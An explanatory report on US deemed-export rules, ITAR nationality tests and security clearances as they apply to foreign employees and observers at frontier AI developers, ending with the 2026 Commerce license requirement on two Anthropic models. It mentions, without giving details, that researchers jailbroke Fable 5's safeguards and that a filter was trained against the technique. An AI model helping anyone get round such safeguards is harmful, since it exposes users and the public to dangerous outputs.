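# Deemed export rules and security clearances as barriers to foreign staff and observers at US AI developers

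## What counts as an export inside the United States?

Two bodies of US law limit what foreign nationals may see inside American companies. Export controls cover sensitive technology even when it stays in the country, because showing it to a foreign national in an American office can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Security rules cover classified information and largely bar non-citizens from the sites that hold it. Both affect frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, since these companies hire from abroad and might one day have to admit observers from other countries.

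A US company can export source code without the file leaving its building. Suppose an employee in a California office shows controlled source code to a fellow engineer, an Indian citizen with an H-1B visa (a US work visa for skilled professionals), and explains how it works. The law treats the company as having exported the code to India. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it requires a government license if sending the code to Delhi would have required one.

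The deemed export rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR. The State Department administers a parallel set of rules for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "export" to include both shipping an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The terms in that definition are technical, and most practical cases depend on what they mean.

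### Technology, release and foreign person

BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate or maintain an item, along with a few related activities such as repair. The information can take any form, from a blueprint to a spoken remark. Controls usually cover only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400 MHz or more. The control on technology for that product then covers only D and E, so a foreign engineer may learn A, B and C without triggering it.

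The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* defines source code as the text a programmer writes and object code as the machine-readable file a compiler makes from it. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, so the company could let its Indian engineer run the compiled program but would need permission to show her the source code. Hardware is treated similarly. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign person in the United States needs no EAR license to operate a controlled item, although receiving the technology behind it may require one. For encryption software, BIS uses a separate definition of export, which covers sending the code out of the country or giving it to a foreign state's embassy or affiliate inside the country.

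A release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either to that person in speech or writing. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release anything, and that potential access is not a release. A foreign engineer whose password would open a folder of controlled files has received nothing until she opens it. Anyone who uses a password to get at the files causes the release and needs authorization for it. Giving out the password also requires authorization if the giver knows that an unlicensed release will follow. In principle, a company could leave controlled files within reach of foreign staff who never look at them, but relying on this would be risky because an export occurs as soon as one of them opens a file and sees the technology.

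The term "foreign person" covers nearly everyone except US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and "protected individuals" under immigration law, who include refugees and people with asylum. Birthplace does not matter. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* mentions tourists, students, researchers, airline crew, military personnel and diplomats. If the engineer in California had held a green card, showing her the code would not have been an export, even though she would still be an Indian citizen.

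### Which country receives the export

The destination of a deemed export helps decide whether the company needs a license. Under the EAR, the destination is the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom therefore counts as British, wherever the release takes place, and so does one who acquires British citizenship and keeps her Indian passport. Similarly, BIS said in an archived Q&A that the requirements for Canada apply to a Chinese citizen who later became Canadian. The rule can also put people at a disadvantage, since by the same reasoning a British citizen who has recently acquired permanent residency in China counts as Chinese.

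Permanent residency in a foreign country can be hard to establish. Commenters on a 2015 draft of the definitions raised this problem, and BIS acknowledged in its 2016 final rule that they had a point but deferred the issue. When a person's status is uncertain, BIS will look at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person has the stronger connection to.

The ITAR are harder on dual nationals than Commerce's rules. They govern "defense articles" on the US Munitions List and related technical data, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) the State Department may add articles that provide "a critical military or intelligence advantage". eCFR's *Foreign person* gives essentially the same definition of a foreign person as Commerce's. But in the copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked in May 2025, a release counts as an export to every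 country where the person has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives the same account of both agencies' nationality tests.

The Commerce Department treats an engineer who moved from Chinese to Canadian citizenship as Canadian, while the State Department treats the same engineer as both Canadian and Chinese. The State Department has proposed counting only current citizenships and residencies, according to *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, because it concluded from experience that a former nationality should not automatically matter. The May 2025 text of the regulations counted former citizenships as well.

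### When a release needs a license

Almost everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether a company needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that shows which controls apply. Items that BIS has jurisdiction over but has not listed fall into a class called EAR99, which companies can release to most people without a license. BIS can also put an item in a temporary class while it decides on a permanent one.

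For listed technology, BIS requires a license if two conditions are both met: the company intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a license. A manager may therefore be free to show a file to a British colleague but need government permission to show it to a Chinese one. The company may still be able to use a license exception, a standing permission to make the transfer without an individual application if it meets set conditions.

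Whether a company needs a license to share technology can depend on the recipient's employer as well as the technology. Commerce keeps an Entity List of organizations to which it restricts exports. In answers from before 2013, BIS considered two Indian nationals connected to organizations on the list. The first is a former employee of one. A US company may hire him and needs a license only for technology that would require one for India. The second is on sabbatical but remains on his organization's staff. A US company that wants to discuss technology with him must apply for a license even though the technology is not controlled for India, because BIS treats a transfer to him as a transfer to his employer.

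BIS can also impose a license requirement without using the list, by informing a single company that it needs a license for a named item or transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes one of these "is informed" letters, which Commerce sent in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

### Published information and fundamental research

Much scientific work lies outside the EAR. Technology or software counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, whether from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. One commenter on the 2015 draft called internet posting a loophole because the site might be obscure, but BIS kept internet posting in the final rule. A manuscript sent to a journal editor or co-author also qualifies if the author intends the contents to become public. After publication,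 a company may discuss the material, other than some encryption software and files for making firearms, with people of any nationality.

The exclusion for fundamental research covers work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The idea dates from a 1985 presidential directive. The exclusion depends on the intention to publish, not on where the research happens, so a corporate laboratory can qualify as well as a university. Once a company decides to keep a result to itself, BIS treats that result as subject to the EAR again. Using a company's proprietary material in open research does not by itself exempt that material. An AI developer that publishes a paper on a training method can talk freely about what is in the paper, but the exclusion does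 not cover the unpublished code behind it.

BIS also excludes the contents of published patents, catalog courses at academic institutions, and "non-proprietary system descriptions". The last category could help a visitor who needs only a general account of how a system is built. On the military side, eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* contains a matching exclusion for public-domain information.

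### Where the rule came from

U.S. law treated some domestic transfers of technology as exports before the present rule existed. An earlier export statute, excerpted by Justia, covered transfers within the United States to the embassy of a controlled country. It also covered transfers to anyone else if the person making them knew or intended that the technology would go on to an unauthorized recipient. The deemed-export rule does not require such knowledge. Commerce placed it in a part of the EAR that dates from March 1996. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* preserves the older wording, which referred to a person's "home country or countries" and left some doubt about how to treat dual nationals. BIS had adopted the most-recent-status test as policy by 2006 and wrote it into the regulations in 2016. In 2018 Congress added the release of technology or source code to a foreign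 person to the statutory definition of an export, now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

BIS's reason for the rule is that no way of disclosing design know-how is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. This is hard to dispute as an account of how people learn skills, and it explains why the rule covers conversation as well as documents. It does not show that every foreign colleague is likely to pass know-how to a foreign government, and the rule does not depend on that assumption.

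### Export control, clearance and visa

An export license covers technology, a security clearance covers classified information, and a visa covers entry to the country and, in some cases, work there. Holding one of these permissions does not grant the others.

Unclassified technology can still be subject to export controls. One commenter on the 2015 draft told BIS that the government could restrict research it had funded only by classifying it. BIS replied in 2016 that this was incorrect because it can control unclassified technology for national security, foreign policy or other reasons. The access rules for controlled and classified technology also differ. A green card holder may see any technology that the EAR cover, but a security clearance normally requires citizenship.

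Authorization to work in the United States does not by itself allow a foreign employee to see controlled technology. BIS does not regulate hiring, so the California company may employ the Indian engineer even if it lacks permission to show her the code. Upadhyay (2026) explains in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that an employer petitioning for an H-1B worker must certify on Form I-129 either that it needs no export license to release controlled technology to the worker, or that it will obtain one before giving access. An employer that signs the certification without checking whether it needs a license may later face consequences for that statement. Upadhyay puts the maximum prison term for willful export violations at 20 years, and criminal fines can reach $1 million per violation.

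### Foreign observers

A foreign observer would be someone whom another state or an international body stations at an AI developer to report on what the company does. A leading AI state might accept observers out of self-interest. Rivals who cannot see what its developers are doing may assume the worst and act on that assumption. They have little reason to believe the state's assurances, but would more readily believe a report from someone they sent themselves.

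The rules fit an observer badly because BIS wrote them with employees and business visitors in mind. An employee picks up controlled technology while doing a job, but an observer's job is to find things out and pass them on. Foreign governments and international organizations are foreign persons under the U.S. Code, so an official on secondment is much like the Indian national on sabbatical from a listed organization, since in both cases the sending body stands to receive whatever the person learns. A US citizen working for an international inspectorate could look at controlled code without any deemed export, but would face the same problem when writing a report for the inspectorate.

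## Which parts of an AI developer's work are controlled?

A frontier AI developer can show a foreign employee most of what is in its offices without government permission. The Commerce Control List has had no entry for AI model weights since November 2026, and it never covered budgets or hiring plans. Licenses matter mainly for advanced chip design, software for cyberattacks, and tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Whether information is controlled depends on what it would help someone make or do, so even a very valuable trade secret may not need a license.

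### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, they make up the working model, so anyone who steals them gets the result of the training run without paying for it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) added weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time. The rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models and required licenses for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world.

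According to the law firm King & Spalding's guide *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a model came under 4E091 if its weights were unpublished ("closed") and its training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls such a threshold a proxy for a model's capabilities. The proxy is rough because two developers can use the same amount of computing and get models of different quality.

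BIS allowed the threshold to rise by adding a note to the entry that exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. For example, if matching that model would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained on 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. This made sense because guarding the closed model's weights would achieve little once anyone could download a model as good. When the rule came out, King & Spalding knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations.

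Under the rule, BIS treated weights as technology, so releasing them to a foreign engineer in California would have counted as a deemed export. But BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan. The exemption depended on the employer's home country, not the engineer's. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a California developer could have worked on the weights without a license, while a British citizen in the California office of a Brazilian company would have needed one.

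A foreign observer could not have relied on the developer's status, because the developer would not have been the observer's employer. A permanent employee of a British agency might have qualified if BIS accepted the agency as an "entity" headquartered in the United Kingdom. Someone from the Chinese government or a Vienna-based inspectorate would not have qualified, because neither China nor Austria was on the list. BIS would have reviewed license applications for end users based outside the listed countries under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally have refused them.

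The rule's security standards for storing weights abroad called for data centers to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country, such as China.

### How the government dropped the rule

The government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and repealed it in November 2026, though some sources say the repeal came in 2025.

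Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, Commerce announced a rescission and told its officials not to enforce the rule, without issuing the further regulation that a repeal requires. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that Commerce had published two versions, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

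The long gap left companies unsure which older chip controls still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that companies still need a license to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, wherever those subsidiaries operate. That control dates from November 2023. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) still described the AI Diffusion Rule as awaiting formal rescission.

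BIS completed the repeal on November 19, 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), also describes the rescission as formal. The change was easy to miss because BIS's press release (2026) presented the new rule as a measure on remote access to chips and did not mention weights.

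As of December 2026, closed weights therefore have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List. Unless another entry covers a particular model, its weights are classified as EAR99, the category for unlisted items, and the developer can let employees of most nationalities handle them. Published weights are not subject to the EAR. BIS can still impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026 for two Anthropic models. That case also raised the question of whether using a model remotely counts as a release.

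### Training code

Training code is the software that feeds data to a model, adjusts its weights and divides the work among thousands of chips. Unpublished training code is source code subject to the EAR, so showing it to a foreign employee is a deemed export in principle. The need for a license depends on whether the code has an entry on the Commerce Control List, and ordinary training code has none. The entry added by the AI Diffusion Rule covered only the weights that training produces.

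BIS recognized that training methods were sensitive, and the security standards in its rule called for data centers to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as strictly as weights. But BIS listed only the weights, which fits awkwardly with its own reason for controlling deemed exports, that people pass on know-how by working side by side. A researcher can't memorize billions of numbers, but she can easily remember how her team fixed an unstable training run and take that knowledge to a foreign competitor. A control on weights is better suited to preventing the theft of files than the loss of such knowledge.

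A developer still has to check whether code that does more than train models is controlled. Encryption software has its own rules, and a program for designing chips may fall under the chip controls even if it is in the same repository as the training code.

### Chips and data centers

BIS controls advanced AI chips under ECCN 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Other entries cover the related software and technology. The hardware causes little difficulty for foreign staff inside the United States, who can walk through a data center and operate the machines without receiving controlled technology, as long as nobody reveals how to design or make them. Plans for the building's power supply and cooling do not normally include information on how to make a chip.

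Chip technology is more sensitive. Developers that design their own chips, or receive confidential design details from a supplier, have the most technology to check for export controls, because an engineer who helps design a new chip may learn the methods that raise its performance above the controlled level. Running a training job on purchased chips requires knowing how to program them, and engineers can learn much of that from published manuals.

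AI developers also need to know whether the chip controls apply to deemed exports, because BIS decides this separately for each control. It exempted the permanent staff of American and allied companies from the control on weights. In 2024 it added exclusions for deemed exports to a rule on quantum computing and other advanced technologies, to avoid disrupting ongoing research. The rule also included a general license for some releases, subject to annual reports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. BIS (2024) invited comments on whether deemed exports of quantum technology should have a different licensing policy.

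An exemption for chip technology would fit this pattern, but a company should confirm that it exists in the current regulations before relying on it. If no exemption applies, the usual deemed-export test applies to any conversation about a controlled chip design with a Chinese engineer in Texas.

The same uncertainty affects nationals of five more countries. The November 2026 rule added license requirements for sending advanced chips and related software and technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk of diversion, meaning that buyers there might pass the items on to someone the United States doesn't want to have them. On its face, the new requirement applies to a Brazilian chip designer at a US company, unless the controls exempt deemed exports or she holds a green card.

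A US employer might also be able to use an exclusion reported by Morrison Foerster. It covers transactions in which the final recipient or user has its headquarters or a parent company in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. The employer could argue that it is the user of any technology its Brazilian designer works with. This argument is risky, because the exclusion fits a shipment of chips to an American-owned data center in Malaysia better than a conversation in California. It would be weaker still for an observer employed by the Brazilian government.

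The addition matters much less to other staff from these countries. A Thai researcher who works on training data has no reason to receive chip designs, and the November rule does not restrict the rest of her work. The effect is therefore likely to be small at a developer that only buys chips and larger at one that designs them.

The part of the rule that attracted most attention now requires an exporter to get a license for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power, and BIS adds together data centers that operate as one network. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a US developer does not become a Chinese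 customer when a Chinese citizen uses its computers as its employee. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change these provisions.

### Cyberattack tools and weapons tests

Frontier developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Testers may ask a model to break into a practice network or to answer questions that someone trying to build a weapon might ask. Such a test could release controlled information to whoever runs it, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how AI developers should screen foreign staff. This can happen even if the model is not on an export control list.

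The EAR cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and can also cover information needed to develop or use those items. A developer's security team may write such tools or have a model write them. A foreign tester could run a compiled attack program on a practice network, but reading its source code might require a license. Openly published attack methods are outside the EAR, and security researchers publish a great deal. The difficult cases involve new methods that the company has kept private, which become more common as models get better at finding them.

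Whether a model's test results on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are controlled also depends on how much detail they include. A score of 62 out of 100 would not help anyone make a weapon, but the questions and answers might. A company could therefore need a license to show a foreign employee the full record of a test, even though it can freely show her the score.

BIS controls items for reasons that include chemical and biological weapons, nuclear proliferation and missile technology. One item may fall under several of these controls, and BIS reviews a license application under every applicable policy. If the State Department alone controls the information, the ITAR apply instead. A separate statute classifies some information about nuclear weapons as Restricted Data.

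The tester may not know which rules apply until the model has answered. According to an article in Just Security, this uncertainty is especially serious for Chinese nationals, because the State Department's policy under the ITAR is to deny them licenses. The article expects that developers will have to keep some employees out of tests meant to draw out weapons-related answers, but can still let them use models for other work. This seems a reasonable line, since a tester looking for dangerous answers is far more likely to receive one than a colleague debugging a website.

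In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that rules intended to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. They point out that in mid-2025 four leading developers disclosed that their models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. The rules could increase the risk if, for example, a developer keeps a foreign biologist away from a test she is best qualified to interpret.

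### Can a model's answer be controlled technology?

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, that a model can produce controlled technology even when the model itself is not controlled. They start from the EAR's definition of technology as "necessary" information, which does not require that a person wrote the information or that it existed before someone asked for it. Frontier models can probably generate information that meets this definition, and also information that the ITAR cover. A foreign employee in the United States who receives such information from a model has received controlled technology, just as if a colleague had told her.

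In BIS's example of the 400 MHz product, the control covers only methods D and E. Suppose the manufacturer has kept both secret, and an Indian engineer at an AI company asks an internal model how to make the product faster. If the model suggests A, B and C, no one needs a license. If it works out D and E, the company may have exported them to India, even though nobody at the company knew them when she asked.

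Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, reads the definition similarly. He wrote in Lawfare that it "arguably" covers the outputs of AI models, such as information for cyberattacks.

The essay in Harvard Law Review gives a good reason not to treat a foreign employee's access to a model as an export merely because the model can produce controlled technology. The EAR leave object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, access to a model should not count as a release merely because outsiders could distill the model, which means training a copy on its answers.

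The same reasoning applies to a controlled answer that a user could obtain but has not. Since 2016, BIS has taken the position that potential access is not a release, which supports this conclusion.

This objection defeats the argument for a general ban based on what a model might produce, but not the narrower argument. Just Security holds that outputs can be controlled "on a transaction-by-transaction basis", so each answer has to be judged by its contents. The Indian engineer receives controlled information only when methods D and E appear on her screen, not when she logs in, much as she would on opening a folder of controlled files.

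Other limits follow from the definitions. An answer that repeats a textbook contains published information, which is outside the EAR. A wrong answer is not necessary for making anything, though the reader may be unable to tell that it is wrong. A working design that a model has assembled from scattered public facts is harder to classify, because the design itself is not public. A company can hardly settle such questions before each reply, so the argument creates a compliance problem for teams that work on weapons, chips or cyberattacks, but it matters little to someone who uses a model to summarize meetings.

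### Work that needs no license

A developer also has a great deal of information that is not technology in the legal sense, such as budgets, staff lists, customer contracts, launch dates and the minutes of most meetings. The company may guard this material closely and require employees to sign confidentiality agreements, but it does not need an export license to share it. A foreign observer who saw no code could still learn from spending plans and schedules how fast the company intends to move.

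Most of a developer's daily work needs no license. According to Just Security, most employees will never need to access or generate controlled information, and checking their immigration status and government restriction lists would be enough screening. This is lawyers' judgment rather than a count, but it fits the law since the removal of 4E091. People who prepare data, write ordinary training code, study a model's behavior, build products or deal with customers mostly handle information that is unlisted, published or not technology.

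The table gives the usual position for an employee who is a foreign person and has no ties to a sanctioned organization.

| Item | Status in December 2026 | Is a license needed to show it to a foreign employee in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No list entry of their own since November 19, 2026; usually EAR99 if closed, outside the EAR if published | Usually no, unless BIS has sent the company a letter requiring one |
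| Training code | No list entry of its own; usually EAR99 if unpublished | Usually no, but encryption and chip-design code need a separate check |
| Chip technology | The Commerce Control List covers technology and software for advanced chips | Possibly, depending on nationality and on whether the control exempts deemed exports |
| Data-center technology | Advanced chips and computers are listed; building and cooling plans usually are not | Usually no for operating the machines; possibly for confidential chip or computer designs |
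| Cyberattack tools | The EAR control some tools and related technology; published methods are outside the EAR | Possibly for unpublished source code and technical details; no for running a compiled program |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear test results | Scores are usually unlisted; detailed answers may come under the EAR, the ITAR or nuclear secrecy law | Usually no for scores; possibly for detailed answers, and some call for more than an export license |
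| Ordinary business information | Not technology under the EAR | No |

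## What happened when Commerce barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide that evening. Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. The main legal doubt is whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export.

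### From a voluntary scheme to a license requirement

Ten days earlier, on June 2, President Trump had issued an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before release, so that officials can check what it could do in a cyberattack. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

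According to Just Security, the news site The Information reported that administration officials had raised the idea of barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models across the industry. Companies objected, and the June order did not include the idea. If the report is right, some officials already saw foreign staff as a risk before anyone had found a fault in Fable 5.

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their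 report.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an "is informed" letter, so it bound Anthropic alone. It required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

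Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, who were not covered by the ban. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship and nationality data. Under a future order, it might therefore be able to cut off only foreign users. Such an order would probably also meet less resistance, since American customers would keep their access.

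Over the following weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on Monday, June 15, and the talks continued for two weeks.

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, which is quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI did this at the government's request,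 so officials obtained a similar restriction without a public license requirement.

A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the license requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk of diversion and on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

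Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm is not neutral, since it represented a company that sued over the first letter, but the omissions matter to any developer deciding how far to rely on foreign staff.

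### Anthropic's foreign employees

The June 12 letter covered employees as well as customers. From that evening, a Canadian researcher in California on a work visa would have needed a license to use Fable 5, even if she had helped build it, while a Canadian colleague with a green card would not. Both could still use Anthropic's other models.

The June 26 letter let the researcher use Mythos 5 again, but she still needed a license for Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use the model with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. This was probably because the two sides settled the terms for Mythos 5 first and nobody dealt separately with employees. Concern about people getting past Fable 5's safeguards can hardly explain it.

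Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned three days after the first letter that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic still trained a new filter within the 18 days, though the loss of foreign staff may have slowed the work. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often.

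The government may also have had employees in mind because it worried about the theft of model weights. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), another Bloomberg story, describes growing concern in Washington that adversaries might steal weights and that company insiders might help them. Restricting foreign employees who can reach the weights would address that concern fairly directly, but stopping other foreign nationals from using Fable 5 would not.

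### The two legal grounds

Commerce has used is-informed letters for years, mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It does not publish the letters, but wider public restrictions often follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found nothing new in the method but called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Lutnick restricted every foreign national instead of naming a suspicious buyer.

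He cited two legal grounds. The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A powerful new AI model fits that description reasonably well, but the procedure is open to question. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the same section requires before Commerce identifies a technology for control. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published their letter.

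Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer in July. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. Speaking of is-informed letters in general, he said that the State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications but that BIS does not need their formal approval to send a letter. If the four members have read section 4817 correctly, that section's procedure still applied to the first ground. Commerce could reply that interim controls exist for emergencies and that a public notice period would defeat their purpose. That is a sensible policy argument, but it may not satisfy the statute.

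The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that this risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported cyberattack capabilities, but says that a worldwide requirement that ignores both country and use has no precedent. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to the essay in Harvard Law Review.

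The best defense of the letter's breadth is that access to a model is easy to share. Someone in Toronto can open an account and give the password to an officer in Beijing, so a restriction on China alone would achieve little. This argument supports a broad control on customers abroad, but it is much weaker for an employee in San Francisco, whom Anthropic has interviewed and whose use of the model it can log.

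It is also unclear what item Commerce was controlling. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule covered only weights. Under the EAR's definition, technology must be necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not name any such item for Fable 5. The definition does mention "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

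Both grounds also depend on an export taking place. One concerns which technologies Commerce may control and the other who might end up with them, but neither expands what counts as an export.

### Does using a model remotely release its technology?

When a customer sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on servers that Anthropic owns or rents, and the customer receives only the answer, not the weights, architecture or source code. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented application of export control law because it targeted mere use of a model.

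BIS had considered similar services in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. In the first, it decided that providing computing capacity, by letting customers store data or run programs on a company's computers, is a service outside the EAR (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). If a customer produces controlled technology on rented machines and sends it abroad, the customer is the exporter.

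The 2011 opinion concerned the provider's foreign technicians. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a cloud company does not need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can reach its customers' controlled data, because it is not the exporter. An AI developer like Anthropic owns the weights on its servers, so this reasoning does not extend to foreign engineers who work on them.

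The 2014 opinion is the closest to the Anthropic case. A company had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about an online store whose customers use software in the cloud "without downloading the product" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). BIS answered that the store does not export the software. A Fable 5 user is in much the same position, since she uses the model without ever having a copy. BIS still lists all three opinions in its public *Advisory Opinions*, and the software industry has relied on them for more than a decade.

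Latham & Watkins cautions that the opinions depend on their facts and that BIS never meant them to cover every kind of cloud computing. In 2014 BIS was not thinking of software that can write a working cyberattack. The government could therefore argue that the Anthropic case is different, but it would need to explain why using a program counts as transferring it if the program's answers are dangerous.

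The 2016 rule makes that explanation harder to defend. It states that potential access is not a release, and it lets a company keep properly encrypted technology on servers in most foreign countries without this counting as an export (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). The export happens when the company gives a foreign person the means to read the technology, such as a decryption key. A Fable 5 customer's password lets the customer put questions to the model but not read its weights.

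Commerce's most promising reply is that customers could train a copy of a model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The danger is real, and Anthropic itself has warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way. The Harvard Law Review essay's comparison with object code counts against this reply. Distillation also requires querying on a massive scale, so it could at most justify controls on customers who do that, and it gives no reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking for a summary of a contract.

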